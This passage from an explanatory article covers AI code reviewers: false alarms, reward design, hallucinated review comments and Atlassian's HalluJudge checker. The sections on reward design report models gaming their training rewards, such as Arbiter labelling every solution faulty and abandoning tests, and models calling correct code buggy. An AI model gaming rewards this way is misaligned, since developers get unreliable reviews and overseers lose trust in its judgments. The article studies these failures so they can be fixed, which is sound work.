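| A crash after release | 120 minutes | 15% |
| A minor bug | 20 minutes | 57% |
| A typo in a code comment | 2 minutes | Never worth posting |

The reviewer should mention a possible crash even if the warning is probably wrong, but not a typo it is certain about, because checking that comment takes more time than fixing the typo is worth. The scoring rules described earlier don't account for this time, since they give any correct answer full credit.

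The result of this calculation depends on how accurately the reviewer estimates p. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to each of several minor bugs. If 80% of them are real, each comment saves 8 minutes on average (0.8 × 20 − 5 − 0.2 × 15). If only 40% are real, each comment wastes 6 minutes on average, but an overconfident reviewer would post them anyway. Calibration therefore matters in code review as well as in answering questions.

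The formula also treats each comment separately, but a developer who has seen many false alarms may start ignoring real ones, which lowers B for every later comment. This is a good reason to set a higher threshold than the formula gives.

Teams can change the balance by instructing the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, to share as many findings as possible, or to do something in between. When automatic checks are used to train a code-writing model, Trębacz and colleagues want them to catch as many mistakes as possible, since no developer has to read the false alarms.

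### Access to the rest of the program

Changing the instructions or the length bonus reduces one kind of error but increases another, while better information can reduce both. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository (all of a project's files) and let it run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than it did with only the diff. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further, according to people who judged its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects.

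For example, a reviewer with repository access can check the SQL injection warning from the first section by opening the lookup code that the diff leaves out. A second model can use the same access to filter the reviewer's comments, as with the agent trained for *CRJudgeBench* (2026).

Extra reasoning also seems to help with false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues reran the reviewer on problems that developers had confirmed, with different limits on its reasoning. Even with a low limit, it found a large share of the serious problems, and raising the limit mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. Tight limits hurt its performance more on code written by Codex than on code written by people. Since the same model writes and reviews Codex's code, it may overlook the same problems in review that it overlooked while writing, though the difference could also come from the kinds of bugs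 in each set.

### How often developers act on a comment

OpenAI's developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

These figures don't measure precision, because a developer may ignore a correct comment when the problem is too small to fix, or make a needless change because of a false one. If precision were about 50%, then with the times in the example above, the reviewer would be worthwhile only if catching a real bug saved more than 25 minutes on average.

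More than 80% of developers' reactions to the comments were positive, but the developers who react may not be typical. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes. This is a more direct measure of a reviewer's usefulness, but they give no figures or comparison group, and OpenAI's code-writing models were also improving. They warn that teams may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

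### Weighting precision in the reward

Other developers have found that precision needs extra weight during training. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf code editor, worked with the training company Applied Compute on a fast bug detector. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, report that early versions flagged many harmless changes. Those versions aimed for a high F1 score, which treats precision and recall equally. The team switched to a more general measure, for which Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026) gives the formula:

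F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Setting β to 1 gives F1, and a lower β gives precision more weight than recall. A reviewer with 50% precision and 80% recall has the same F1, 0.62, as one with 80% precision and 50% recall. With β = 0.5, which Cognition chose, the more precise reviewer scores 0.71 and the other 0.54.

F_β describes performance over many code changes, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt. Feng and colleagues approximated it with

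½ × precision + recall

Recall probably has the larger weight because the starting model's recall was low, even though the team was trying to reduce false alarms. Each weight reflects how much F_β rises when that measure improves slightly from its starting level. The ratio of the precision weight to the recall weight is therefore recall² / (β² × precision²), using the starting values. With β = 0.5, a ratio of one half implies that the starting model's recall was only about 35% of its precision. With β = 1 and the same starting model, precision would have had an eighth of the weight of recall.

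The training data also included changes with no known bugs. Reporting nothing on one of these earns the full reward of 1.5, and reporting anything earns 0. Suppose the model assigns a nonzero probability to only one bug. Reporting it earns 1.5 if the bug is real, and reporting nothing earns 1.5 if it isn't, so the model should report the bug only when that probability is above 50%.

Some false alarms had a simpler cause. The model had no efficient tool for looking up a variable's definition, so it kept reporting bugs that the definition would have ruled out. The team added such a tool and retrained the model, a fix consistent with OpenAI's experience with repository access.

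On new tasks like those in training, the detector started 0.09 behind Claude Opus 4.6 on F1 and caught up. On bugs from Cognition's own code, the gap shrank only from 0.49 to 0.29, so much of what it learned didn't carry over to unfamiliar code.

### How a reward for real bugs can produce false ones

A model can learn to invent bugs even if it never earns a reward for doing so. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small models to judge short Python functions, half of them correct and half with one planted bug. A model could call a function correct, which always earned a fixed reward b. Or it could call the function buggy and give an input meant to make it fail, which earned r if the function failed on that input and nothing otherwise.

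On a buggy function, an honest attempt earns p × r on average, where p is the chance that the model's input works. Calling the function correct earns b. When p × r was slightly below b, both models ended up calling almost every function correct.

Raising r fixed this, but raising it too far caused the opposite problem. When p × r was twice b, the models recognised correct functions about as often as before training. When it was three times b, one model's rate fell from 80% to 45% and the other's from 74% to 52%, and they called about half of the correct functions buggy. They were never rewarded for this, since no input can expose a bug in a correct function. It happened because training that makes "buggy" more likely on faulty functions also makes it more likely on correct ones.

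When Bottman and Oblomkov trained one of the models only on buggy functions, it soon called every correct function buggy too. The experiments were single runs of models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the exact thresholds may not apply to larger ones. But they strongly support including correct code in a reviewer's training. Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained planted bugs, which may have encouraged it to invent others, although its raters were told to prefer accurate critiques.

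### Asking for evidence

Requiring a failing input also discourages guessing. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Arbiter to judge solutions to programming competitions. When they rewarded only the verdict, Arbiter could earn most of the reward by calling every solution faulty, because 85% of them were. It nearly stopped running tests, dropping from 4.9 tool calls per attempt to less than one, and its accuracy on separate problems stayed below 60%.

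They then gave only 0.05 points for correctly rejecting a program and 0.75 for finding an input that broke it, with smaller amounts for intermediate steps. Arbiter's success at breaking faulty programs rose from 41% to 63%, and its accuracy on a test with both correct and faulty programs rose from 71% to 87%.

Deng and colleagues also tried penalising the model for approving a faulty program. On hard problems, the share of its approvals that were right rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs it rejected rose from 23% to 37%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

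Many useful review comments, such as a warning that code will be hard to maintain, can't be demonstrated with a failing input. *Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) instead rewarded a reviewer model for covering a checklist of known problems in each pull request. Without a penalty for length, the model wrote very long reviews that covered no more of the checklist than shorter ones. The test includes pull requests with no bugs, where the right response is "No comment", but these make up only 10% of the score. On the rest, the score doesn't directly penalise an invented problem.

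Another option is to judge a critique by its results. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a critic to help another model revise its programs. After one round of critique and revision, 11.8% of programs passed their tests, and after three rounds, 15.2% did. Only 0.85% went from right to wrong. This method discourages invented bugs that lead to broken code, but it does little about false warnings that lead to harmless changes, because the revised program still passes its tests.

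## How often fine-tuned models invent problems in code changes

Finding out whether training has made a code-review model invent fewer problems requires counting the invented problems, either by hand or with a program that can recognise them. In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, posted in August 2025, Liu and colleagues at the University of Melbourne counted them by hand and tested 26 ways of detecting them automatically.

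They fine-tuned three small models on CodeReviewer, a public collection of about 118,000 code changes from GitHub, each paired with a human reviewer's comment. Two were general models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The third, CCT5, has only 220 million parameters and had already been trained on 1.5 million code changes. Each model then reviewed the same 264 new changes from the diff alone, which gave 792 comments to label. For comparison, versions of the same models wrote commit messages for another 268 diffs. Commit messages are the short descriptions programmers attach to their own changes.

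### Labelling a comment

The annotators took each comment through a flowchart:

1. Does it make the same point as the human reviewer's comment? If so, it isn't a hallucination.
2. If not, does it clearly conflict with the diff, the task or itself? If so, it is a hallucination, and the annotator picks a type. If the annotator can't tell without checking facts outside the diff, the label is "unsure".
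3. If there is no conflict, does it raise a specific concern or suggestion? The label is then "informative", and otherwise "uninformative".

There are five types of hallucination, the last of which is "other". The table gives an example of each of the rest.

| Type | Model's comment | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input inconsistency | "I think we should use Trim() here as well" | The new code already uses `Trim()` |
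| Logic inconsistency | A test should check that a value is a `dict` "and not a `dict`" | The comment contradicts itself |
| Input repetition | "input[form] polyfill, cannot load conditionally" | The model copied a note from the code |
| Intent deviation | "This is a bug fix", followed by a description of the fix | It describes the change without reviewing it |

In another input inconsistency, a change to a Java file added a constant `ORDER_PATH` with the value `"orderPath"`, and CCT5 commented, "I think this should be orderPath instead of orderPathKey." `orderPathKey` appears nowhere in the diff, and the value is already what the comment asks for. The lines just above define `"likeKey"` and `"matchKey"`, so the model may have blended the new name with its neighbours. A programmer would see the mistake at once, but would still have to stop and check the code.

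A comment with several claims gets the label of its worst one. In one example, a comment states that a variable is a certain kind of list, which the diff can't confirm, and warns that a line will overwrite the list, which the diff contradicts. The whole comment counts as an input inconsistency.

Two of the researchers labelled the samples. Over two pilot rounds, their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.36 to 0.56 for review comments, but only from 0.30 to 0.38 for commit messages. They then split the remaining samples and checked each other's work.

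Diffs are hard for people to read too, and one of the paper's own examples seems to be mislabelled. A change to a program called Nomad keeps the old way of reading a recovery file for protocol versions below 3 and adds a new way for version 3 and later. CCT5 generated the commit message "fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3". Liu and colleagues call this a hallucination because, they say, the change adds support for versions *below* 3. But the old code already handled those versions, and the programmer's own message describes adding support for version 3, so CCT5's message looks about right.

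### Nearly half, or a quarter, or most

The table shows how the annotators labelled the review comments.

| Label | CCT5 | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input inconsistency | 26.5% | 23.9% | 24.6% |
| Logic inconsistency | 14.0% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Intent deviation | 0.8% | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| Input repetition | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| **All hallucinations** | **47.0%** | **46.2%** | **42.8%** |
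| Unsure | 22.0% | 41.3% | 43.2% |
| Uninformative | 20.1% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Informative, or same point as the human | 11.0% | 10.9% | 10.2% |

Only about one comment in nine or ten was clearly worth having.

The headline figure of "approximately 50%" uses a broad definition of hallucination, which includes comments that describe a bug fix instead of reviewing it. Such comments are useless but may be true. Comments that conflict with the diff are the closest match to invented problems, and their rate is about a quarter for all three models. Adding comments that contradict themselves raises the rate to 40.5% for CCT5 and to 28.4% and 26.5% for the other two.

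The "unsure" comments have a larger effect. Liu and colleagues found four common reasons for the label. The comment might depend on something outside the diff, such as whether `False` is the default value of a setting. It might not make clear which line it was about, or be too badly written to understand. It might also conflict with a human comment that was itself unclear. None of these comments count as hallucinations in the published rates. The next table shows how the rates change under other assumptions.

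| Treatment of "unsure" comments | CCT5 | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None are hallucinations | 47.0% | 46.2% | 42.8% |
| Leave them out of the calculation | 60.3% | 78.7% | 75.4% |
| All are hallucinations | 69.0% | 87.5% | 86.0% |

For Qwen, the rate could be anywhere from 43% to 86%. The strict rule in *HalluJudge*, which counts a claim as ungrounded unless the diff supports it, would give roughly the higher figure. That figure is probably too high, because it includes some comments that were just hard to understand. The order of the models is also uncertain, since CCT5 has the highest rate in the first row and the lowest in the other two.

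The comparison with commit messages is much more reliable. The models hallucinated in 14.2% to 21.6% of those, and even if every message marked unsure were a hallucination, the highest rate would be 38.0%, still below the lowest possible rate for review comments. A commit message only has to describe what is in the diff, whereas a reviewer has to find something wrong with it. Training also pushed the models to find problems, because it included no changes that a reviewer had left without comment.

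### Learning to sound like a reviewer

The models probably learned some of these habits from the human comments in their training data. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, inspected 383 random training pairs from CodeReviewer and judged 184 (48%) unsuitable for teaching a model to review a diff. In 98 pairs, the comment asked for no change. Many of these comments were questions, and 32 were remarks, often by programmers about their own code. A model that imitates such remarks will write comments like "This is a temporary fix", which Liu and colleagues label intent deviation.

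In another 61 pairs, the comment might have been useful but depended on something outside the diff, such as another file or an earlier conversation. The human reviewer knew this context, but the model cannot work it out. Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that such examples teach a model to guess a review rather than infer one from the code. As with the birthdays described earlier, the model learns what an answer sounds like without having the information needed to produce it.

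The `orderPath` change is a small example of the problem. According to the human comment that CCT5 should have matched, programmers could previously sort results only by the field they were searching, which made no sense for full-text search. Nobody could write that background from the one added line.

Cleaning the data automatically is difficult. Centellas-Claros and colleagues asked two older OpenAI models to pick out the suitable pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo did somewhat better than chance, while GPT-4o-mini often rejected most of the pairs, including good ones.

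All three models in the Melbourne study are far weaker than the reviewers that companies now deploy, so 43% to 47% isn't an estimate for current tools. The next section gives rates for stronger models. Liu and colleagues left out commercial models because of the cost. They prompted larger open models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them, then dropped them because their comments shared less wording with the human ones. The study found that shared wording is a poor guide to whether a comment is true, so the larger models may have hallucinated less.

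Deployed reviewers also have more information. GitHub's *New public preview features in Copilot code review* (2025) describes a reviewer that looks up code elsewhere in the project and combines its findings with those of conventional code-checking programs. Such a reviewer could answer many of the questions that led annotators to choose "unsure", such as the default value of a setting. But however good the model is, anyone who checks its comments against the diff alone will still be unable to judge some of them, perhaps more often if the model uses knowledge from the rest of the project.

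### Detecting hallucinated comments automatically

The 26 automatic measures fall into five groups. The first two groups need a human comment on the same change, so they can help developers test a model but can't screen its comments once the model is deployed.

- Overlap counts how many short runs of words the model's comment shares with the human one. The measure is BLEU-4, which uses runs of one to four words.
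- Entailment uses a separate model to estimate whether the model's comment follows logically from the human one.
- Similarity converts the comment and the diff into lists of numbers and measures how close they are, on the theory that an irrelevant comment will be further away.
- Confidence averages how strongly a model favours each token in the comment, on the theory that a model is less sure when it makes things up.
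- Attribution estimates how much each part of the diff influenced each token of the comment.

Attribution needs a little more explanation. For an input token x and an output token y, the score is

x × ∂y/∂x

where x stands for the numbers that represent the input token. The second factor measures how much the model's score for y would change if those numbers changed slightly. Liu and colleagues took the highest score for each output token and averaged these over the comment. They did this separately for changed lines, unchanged lines, the whole diff and the comment's own earlier words. They expected hallucinated comments to draw less on the changed lines.

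In one example, a programmer added a third argument, `false`, to a function call that already passed `tlsClientConfig`. Qwen's comment recommended passing `tlsClientConfig`. The attribution scores show that the comment drew mostly on the unchanged parts of the line and hardly at all on `false`.

Over all the comments, though, no single measure detected hallucinations well. The best had an ROC-AUC of 56.6%, which is the probability that a hallucinated comment scores higher than a good one. Random guessing would give 50%. For commit messages, the best single measure reached 61.7%.

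The best measure for review comments was a confidence score from Llama, but hallucinated comments scored slightly higher, contrary to the theory. Its performance also depended heavily on which model had written the comment, reaching 71.2% on CCT5's comments but 48.2% on Llama's own and 44.5% on Qwen's. A detector set up using CCT5 would therefore do a little worse than chance if the developer switched to Qwen.

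Averaging token probabilities may be part of the problem. In the `orderPathKey` comment, almost all the wording is stock phrases that a model would write with confidence, and the error is in one name. If nine tokens have a probability of 95% and the decisive one has 20%, the average is still 87.5%. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 14 models that edit code. Across the models, the lowest token probability was a better-calibrated guide to whether an edit was correct than the average was.

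That may not make confidence a reliable detector. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) looked at the least confident tenth of the tokens in generated programs and found that confidence in those tokens still didn't reliably separate right programs from wrong ones. On one benchmark, two models were more confident in those tokens when the program was wrong. Neither study covers review comments, but both suggest that a model can have high confidence in the token it gets wrong.

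Liu and colleagues improved detection by combining the measures with logistic regression, which gives each measure a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the comment is hallucinated. ROC-AUC rose to 69.1% with all the measures. It was 66% without the two that need a human comment, which is encouraging for use on new code. For commit messages, the combined measures reached 75.3%.

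Even 69.1% may be too high. The weights were fitted to the labelled comments, and the paper describes no separate test set, so the regression may have partly fitted quirks of this sample. The test also excluded the unsure and uninformative comments, leaving 440 fairly clear ones out of 792.

About 359 of the 440 comments were hallucinated, so a program that called every comment a hallucination would be right 81.6% of the time. The combined detector's reported accuracy was 82.7%, or about five more comments classified correctly. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues took the weak results as a reason to use a judge model instead, which the next section covers.

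### Why shared wording doesn't help

CCT5 had the best BLEU-4 score on code review (5.58%, against 5.43% for Qwen and 5.28% for Llama) and also the highest hallucination rate, though only by two comments out of 264 (124 against 122, or 47.0% against 46.2%). The model with the best BLEU-4 score was therefore not more truthful, but these results don't show that a higher score makes a model hallucinate more.

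BLEU scores a review comment by its word overlap with a human's comment, without checking either against the code. Review comments often start with "I think this should be … instead of …", and those words raise a model's score if the human used them too, regardless of which names the model fills in. CCT5 seems to have learned such phrases well. A fifth of its comments were uninformative, a far larger share than for the other two models.

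BLEU also gives good comments low scores. *CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a change that checks whether an ID consists entirely of zeros. The human reviewer wondered whether converting the ID to text would be slow. A model-generated comment pointed out that the all-zero case was unusual and suggested a simpler check. Both are reasonable comments on the same line, but the model's scored only 0.0458 out of 1 on BLEU.

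This weakness persists with better models. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, had four experienced developers judge whether comments by models such as GPT-5.2 had found known defects. BLEU-4's agreement with the developers was 0.27, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. The best judge model, which checked whether a comment identified a particular defect, reached 0.73. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) found that measures of shared wording were still by far the most common in the field.

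### Scoring a comment against the change

CRScore doesn't use the human comment. It first lists what a review of the change might reasonably mention. A small language model writes claims about what the change does and its possible effects. Conventional analysis programs add any code smells, which are patterns that suggest a deeper flaw, and simpler faults such as unused variables.

CRScore then compares each sentence of the review with each item on the list, using a model that measures similarity of meaning. A pair counts as a match if its similarity is above 0.73. This gives three scores:

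- Conciseness is the share of the review's sentences that match something on the list, and works like precision.
- Comprehensiveness is the share of the list that the review covers, and works like recall.
- Relevance combines them in the same way as F1.

Suppose a review has four sentences, and two of them match, covering two of the five items on the list. Conciseness is 0.5, comprehensiveness is 0.4 and relevance is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.44.

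Naik and colleagues tested this on 300 changes from CodeReviewer, with reviews by nine systems. CRScore's relevance score had a correlation of 0.54 with human ratings (1 would mean identical rankings), compared with zero for BLEU and 0.61 for GPT-4o acting as a judge with access to the human comment. Although the human raters could add and remove items, they worked from a corrected version of CRScore's own list, which may have biased the result in CRScore's favour.

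Raters also scored the original human comments, which averaged 2.13 out of 5 for relevance. GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards, averaged 2.9. A model trained to imitate the human comments is therefore copying reviews that raters found less relevant than GPT-3.5's. *CRScore++* (Kapadnis, Naik and Rosé, 2025) followed with a reinforcement learning method for review comments that combines feedback from a language model and code-checking tools.

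CRScore is an imperfect test for hallucination because the list of claims it compares reviews against can itself contain hallucinations. Human checkers found 82.6% of the claims correct, and most of the false ones came from misreading the code or assuming too much from a small part of it. A review that made the same mistake would get credit for it.

The other gap is that CRScore checks whether a sentence is on topic, not whether it is true. The SQL injection warning from the first section should score badly, because an accurate list for that change would contain nothing about databases. But the `orderPathKey` comment might score well, because the list would probably include a claim that the change adds a constant with the value `orderPath`, which is close in meaning to a sentence about renaming `orderPathKey` to `orderPath`. Comments that quote code are a known weak spot, making up 45% of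 the reviews that CRScore greatly overrated but only 28% of all reviews.

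## HalluJudge: checking review comments against the code at Atlassian

HalluJudge is designed to catch the false but on-topic comments that CRScore misses. It uses a judge model to check whether the diff supports the comment. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tested it on comments from RovoDev Code Reviewer, an AI reviewer that the software company Atlassian built and uses on its own code. HalluJudge doesn't need a human comment for comparison, so a company could run it on each new one before posting the comment.

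### What counts as a hallucination

Stated formally, the rule from the first section treats the diff D as a set of facts and the review comment as a set of claims. A grounding function G gives each claim c a value:

G(c) = 1 if at least one element of D directly supports c, and 0 otherwise

A comment is hallucinated if G(c) = 0 for any of its claims. A half-right claim also gets 0.

The judge model doesn't answer yes or no. It scores the whole comment from 0 to 4:

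| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The diff supports every claim |
| 1 | It supports most claims, with minor inconsistencies |
| 2 | It supports some claims and not others |
| 3 | It supports very little |
| 4 | It supports nothing, or contradicts the comment |

Under the formal definition, a comment is free of hallucination only if it scores 0. The paper gives a cut-off only for an experiment that combines several prompts, where any score above 0 counts towards labelling the comment a hallucination. If the same rule applies to single prompts, a judge that gives slightly doubtful comments a 1 will flag many good ones.

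### The four prompts

All four prompts contain the task, the definition and the scale, and request a short explanation with the score. The direct prompt adds nothing, and the few-shot prompt adds five examples, one for each score. The multi-step prompt tells the judge to trace each claim to particular lines, check whether those lines fully support it, look for conflicts, and consider whether the diff provides enough context.

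The tree-of-thoughts prompt sets out four lines of reasoning, or branches:

1. Assume the comment is supported, and find the parts of the diff that support each claim.
2. Assume it isn't, and look for claims that contradict the diff, lack support or depend on outside assumptions.
3. Match every sentence of the comment to lines in the diff.
4. Work out what the comment would need to know from outside the diff, and whether it stays within the scope of the change.

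The judge then compares the evidence from the branches, resolves any conflicts and bases its score on the strongest evidence. The second branch probably helps because hallucinated comments tend to sound plausible, and a model that looks only for support may find some.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues show how two of the prompts handled the `isPresent()` comment from the first section, which treats a plain string as an `Optional`. With both prompts, the judge gave it a 4, because the new code calls `.length()` on the same value. The tree-of-thoughts explanation also suggests a cause. The surrounding method returns an `Optional<String>`, and the reviewer may have confused its type with that of the string. (This explanation has five branches, with different names from the four in the published prompt, so the judge may have departed from its instructions or used another version of them.)

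### Results on 143 labelled comments

The researchers sampled 97 merged pull requests from 14 Atlassian projects in five programming languages. RovoDev reviewed them using Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5, and produced 143 comments. Two annotators labelled each comment by reading the diff, and a third settled disagreements. They found 32 hallucinated comments (22%) and 111 grounded ones. The margin of error on the 22% is about 7 percentage points, and the paper doesn't break the figure down by model.

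That is about half the rate for the fine-tuned models in the previous section, even though this definition is stricter. The models here are much stronger, but the code and the annotators also differ.

Two judge models, Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then scored the comments. The costs of the last three prompts for each judge are calculated from the published differences.

| Judge | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per check |
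|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | Direct | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | $0.009 |
| Gemini 3 | Tree of thoughts | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | $0.014 |
| Gemini 3 | Few-shot | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | up to $0.010 |
| Gemini 3 | Multi-step | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | up to $0.012 |
| GPT-5.1 | Direct | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 | $0.004 |
| GPT-5.1 | Tree of thoughts | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 | $0.011 |
| GPT-5.1 | Few-shot | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 | up to $0.005 |
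| GPT-5.1 | Multi-step | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 | up to $0.007 |

The paper's summary reports an F1 of 0.85 and a cost of $0.009, but these figures come from different prompts. The tree-of-thoughts prompt has the best F1, 0.85, and costs about $0.014 per comment. The direct prompt costs $0.009 per comment and has an F1 of 0.82. Both are cheap, even though RovoDev writes more than 40,000 comments a month. Checking all of them would cost about $360 with the direct prompt or $560 with the tree of thoughts.

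Longer instructions didn't reliably help, since the few-shot and multi-step prompts did slightly worse than the direct one. Combining the scores from all four prompts gave Gemini an F1 of 0.81, lower than the tree-of-thoughts prompt alone, which suggests that the prompts tend to fail on the same comments. With only 143 comments, small differences between prompts could be due to chance.

### What the 0.85 probably measures

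The paper defines precision and recall in terms of hallucinated comments, so a recall of 0.85 should mean that the judge caught 85% of them. But that is impossible with 32 hallucinated comments, because catching 27 gives 0.84 and catching 28 gives 0.88. The recalls of 0.74, 0.73 and 0.64 are impossible for the same reason.

The F1 for GPT-5.1's few-shot prompt is also odd. The table has 0.67, but a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.64 give 2 × 0.75 × 0.64 / (0.75 + 0.64), or 0.69. Rounding can't explain the difference. There is a similar mismatch for the combined GPT-5.1 prompts.

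The most likely explanation is that each published figure is an average of the scores for hallucinated and grounded comments, weighted by the number of comments in each class. This is a standard option in statistics software. An F1 averaged this way doesn't have to equal the F1 calculated from the average precision and recall.

The few-shot row fits this explanation if the judge caught 21 of the 32 hallucinated comments and wrongly flagged 41 of the 111 grounded ones:

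| | Hallucinated class | Grounded class | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 21/62 = 0.34 | 70/81 = 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 21/32 = 0.66 | 70/111 = 0.63 | 0.64 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

This is an inference, because the paper doesn't mention averaging over classes. It mentions 24 experimental configurations, but two judges and four prompts make only eight. Each published figure could therefore be an average over three groups of comments, such as one for each model that wrote them, which could produce similar oddities.

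If the figures are class-weighted, recall is the same as accuracy, the share of all comments that the judge labelled correctly. A filter that passed every comment would label 111 of the 143 correctly, scoring 0.78. The best judge's 0.85 would mean about 122 correct labels, only 11 more, and GPT-5.1 would do worse than this filter with every prompt. HalluJudge compares better on F1, where passing every comment would give a weighted score of 0.68, well below 0.85 though slightly above GPT-5.1 with the few-shot prompt.

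### Filtering 1,000 comments

The difference between the two readings matters to anyone using the judge as a filter. Suppose a reviewer writes 1,000 comments, of which 220 are hallucinated. If precision and recall on the hallucinated class are both 0.85, the judge catches 187 of the 220 and wrongly removes 33 good comments.

Under the class-weighted reading, several sets of counts fit the best row. In one set, the judge catches 22 of the 32 hallucinated comments and wrongly flags 11 grounded ones. The table applies those rates and the few-shot rates above to the same 1,000 comments.

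| Filter | Comments posted | Hallucinated comments posted | Grounded comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 220 (22%) | 0 |
| Best judge, 0.85 on the hallucinated class | 780 | 33 (4%) | 33 |
| Best judge, class-weighted reading | 772 | 69 (9%) | 77 |
| GPT-5.1 few-shot, class-weighted reading | 568 | 76 (13%) | 288 |

Even on the less favourable reading, the best judge would cut the share of hallucinated comments by more than half, which may justify removing 77 grounded comments. The few-shot GPT-5.1 judge would remove two grounded comments for every hallucinated one, which few teams would want.

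### Comparing the judge with developers' reactions

Bitbucket, the Atlassian service that hosts these pull requests, lets developers give a comment a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues collected 2,000 RovoDev comments over three months and kept the 557 with a reaction. Of these, 370 (66%) had a thumbs-up. The paper compares the reactions with the judge's verdicts in two ways:

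- **Consistency** is the share of the comments passed by the judge that had a thumbs-up.
- **Coverage** is the share of the thumbs-up comments that the judge passed.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures and are approximate.

| Judge and prompt | Consistency | Coverage | Average | Thumbs-up comments flagged | Thumbs-down comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
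| Gemini 3, tree of thoughts | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 35% | 37% |
| Gemini 3, direct | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 35% | 42% |
| Gemini 3, few-shot | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 38% | 40% |
| Gemini 3, multi-step | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1, tree of thoughts | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 46% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1, direct | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, few-shot | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 47% | 53% |
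| GPT-5.1, multi-step | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 43% | 52% |
| *Pass every comment* | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0% | 0% |

The paper's summary reports that 67% of HalluJudge's assessments align with developers' preferences. That figure is the average of two scores for Gemini's direct prompt, 0.69 and 0.65, not a share of assessments. On the same measure, passing every comment would score 0.83, and passing a random 65% of comments would score about 0.66.

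With that prompt, the judge's verdicts actually matched the developers' about 57% of the time. The judge passed about 240 of the 370 thumbs-up comments and flagged about 79 of the 187 thumbs-down ones. Passing every comment would have matched the developers 66% of the time.

The last two columns don't support Tantithamthavorn and colleagues' conclusion that the prompts that detect hallucinations best also match developers' preferences best. Gemini with the tree-of-thoughts prompt did best on the labelled comments, but it flagged liked and disliked comments at almost the same rate. GPT-5.1 with the same prompt had the widest gap, 12 points, but one of the lower averages.

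The judges also flagged a far larger share of comments here than the annotators had in the labelled sample. Depending on the prompt, Gemini flagged 36% to 39% of the 557 comments and GPT-5.1 flagged 46% to 50%, whereas the annotators had found 22% of the labelled sample hallucinated. Comments that attract a reaction might be worse than average, but false alarms probably explain part of the difference.

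### What a thumbs-up measures

The weak match could be due to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as much as to the judge. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may dislike a true comment because it is trivial, or approve a false one out of politeness. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Atlassian built the reviewer, quotes a developer who wrote "Good suggestion. Incorrect." and added that the comment had pointed to something worth explaining in the code. Another wrote, "Nope we were wrong, the AI was right!", which shows that a developer's first reaction can also be mistaken.

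Few developers click the buttons, so those who do may not be typical of the rest. The comments had also probably been through RovoDev's filters, which may have removed the most obvious hallucinations and left the judge with harder cases.

There is more data on whether developers changed the code after a comment, since this can be recorded for every comment posted. Developers at Atlassian changed the code after 38.7% of RovoDev's comments, compared with 44.45% of human ones. But these rates also depend on how the comments are written. Suggested code, for example, makes a comment easier to act on, whether or not the comment is true. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) found that including suggested code was the best predictor of whether developers resolved an AI comment, multiplying the odds by 1.62. At that ratio, a comment with a 40% chance of leading to a change would have a 52% chance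 with suggested code.

### Filters that companies already use

RovoDev has two filters of its own. The first uses gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check whether each comment agrees with the code change, much like HalluJudge's direct prompt. The second uses a small language model to predict whether a comment will lead a developer to change the code.

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* reports that the second filter made the tool's comments match human ones much better, while the factual check had "minimal impact". The factual check may still have removed hallucinations, because a comment can be true without matching anything a human reviewer wrote. But Atlassian had little evidence that the check was worth running.

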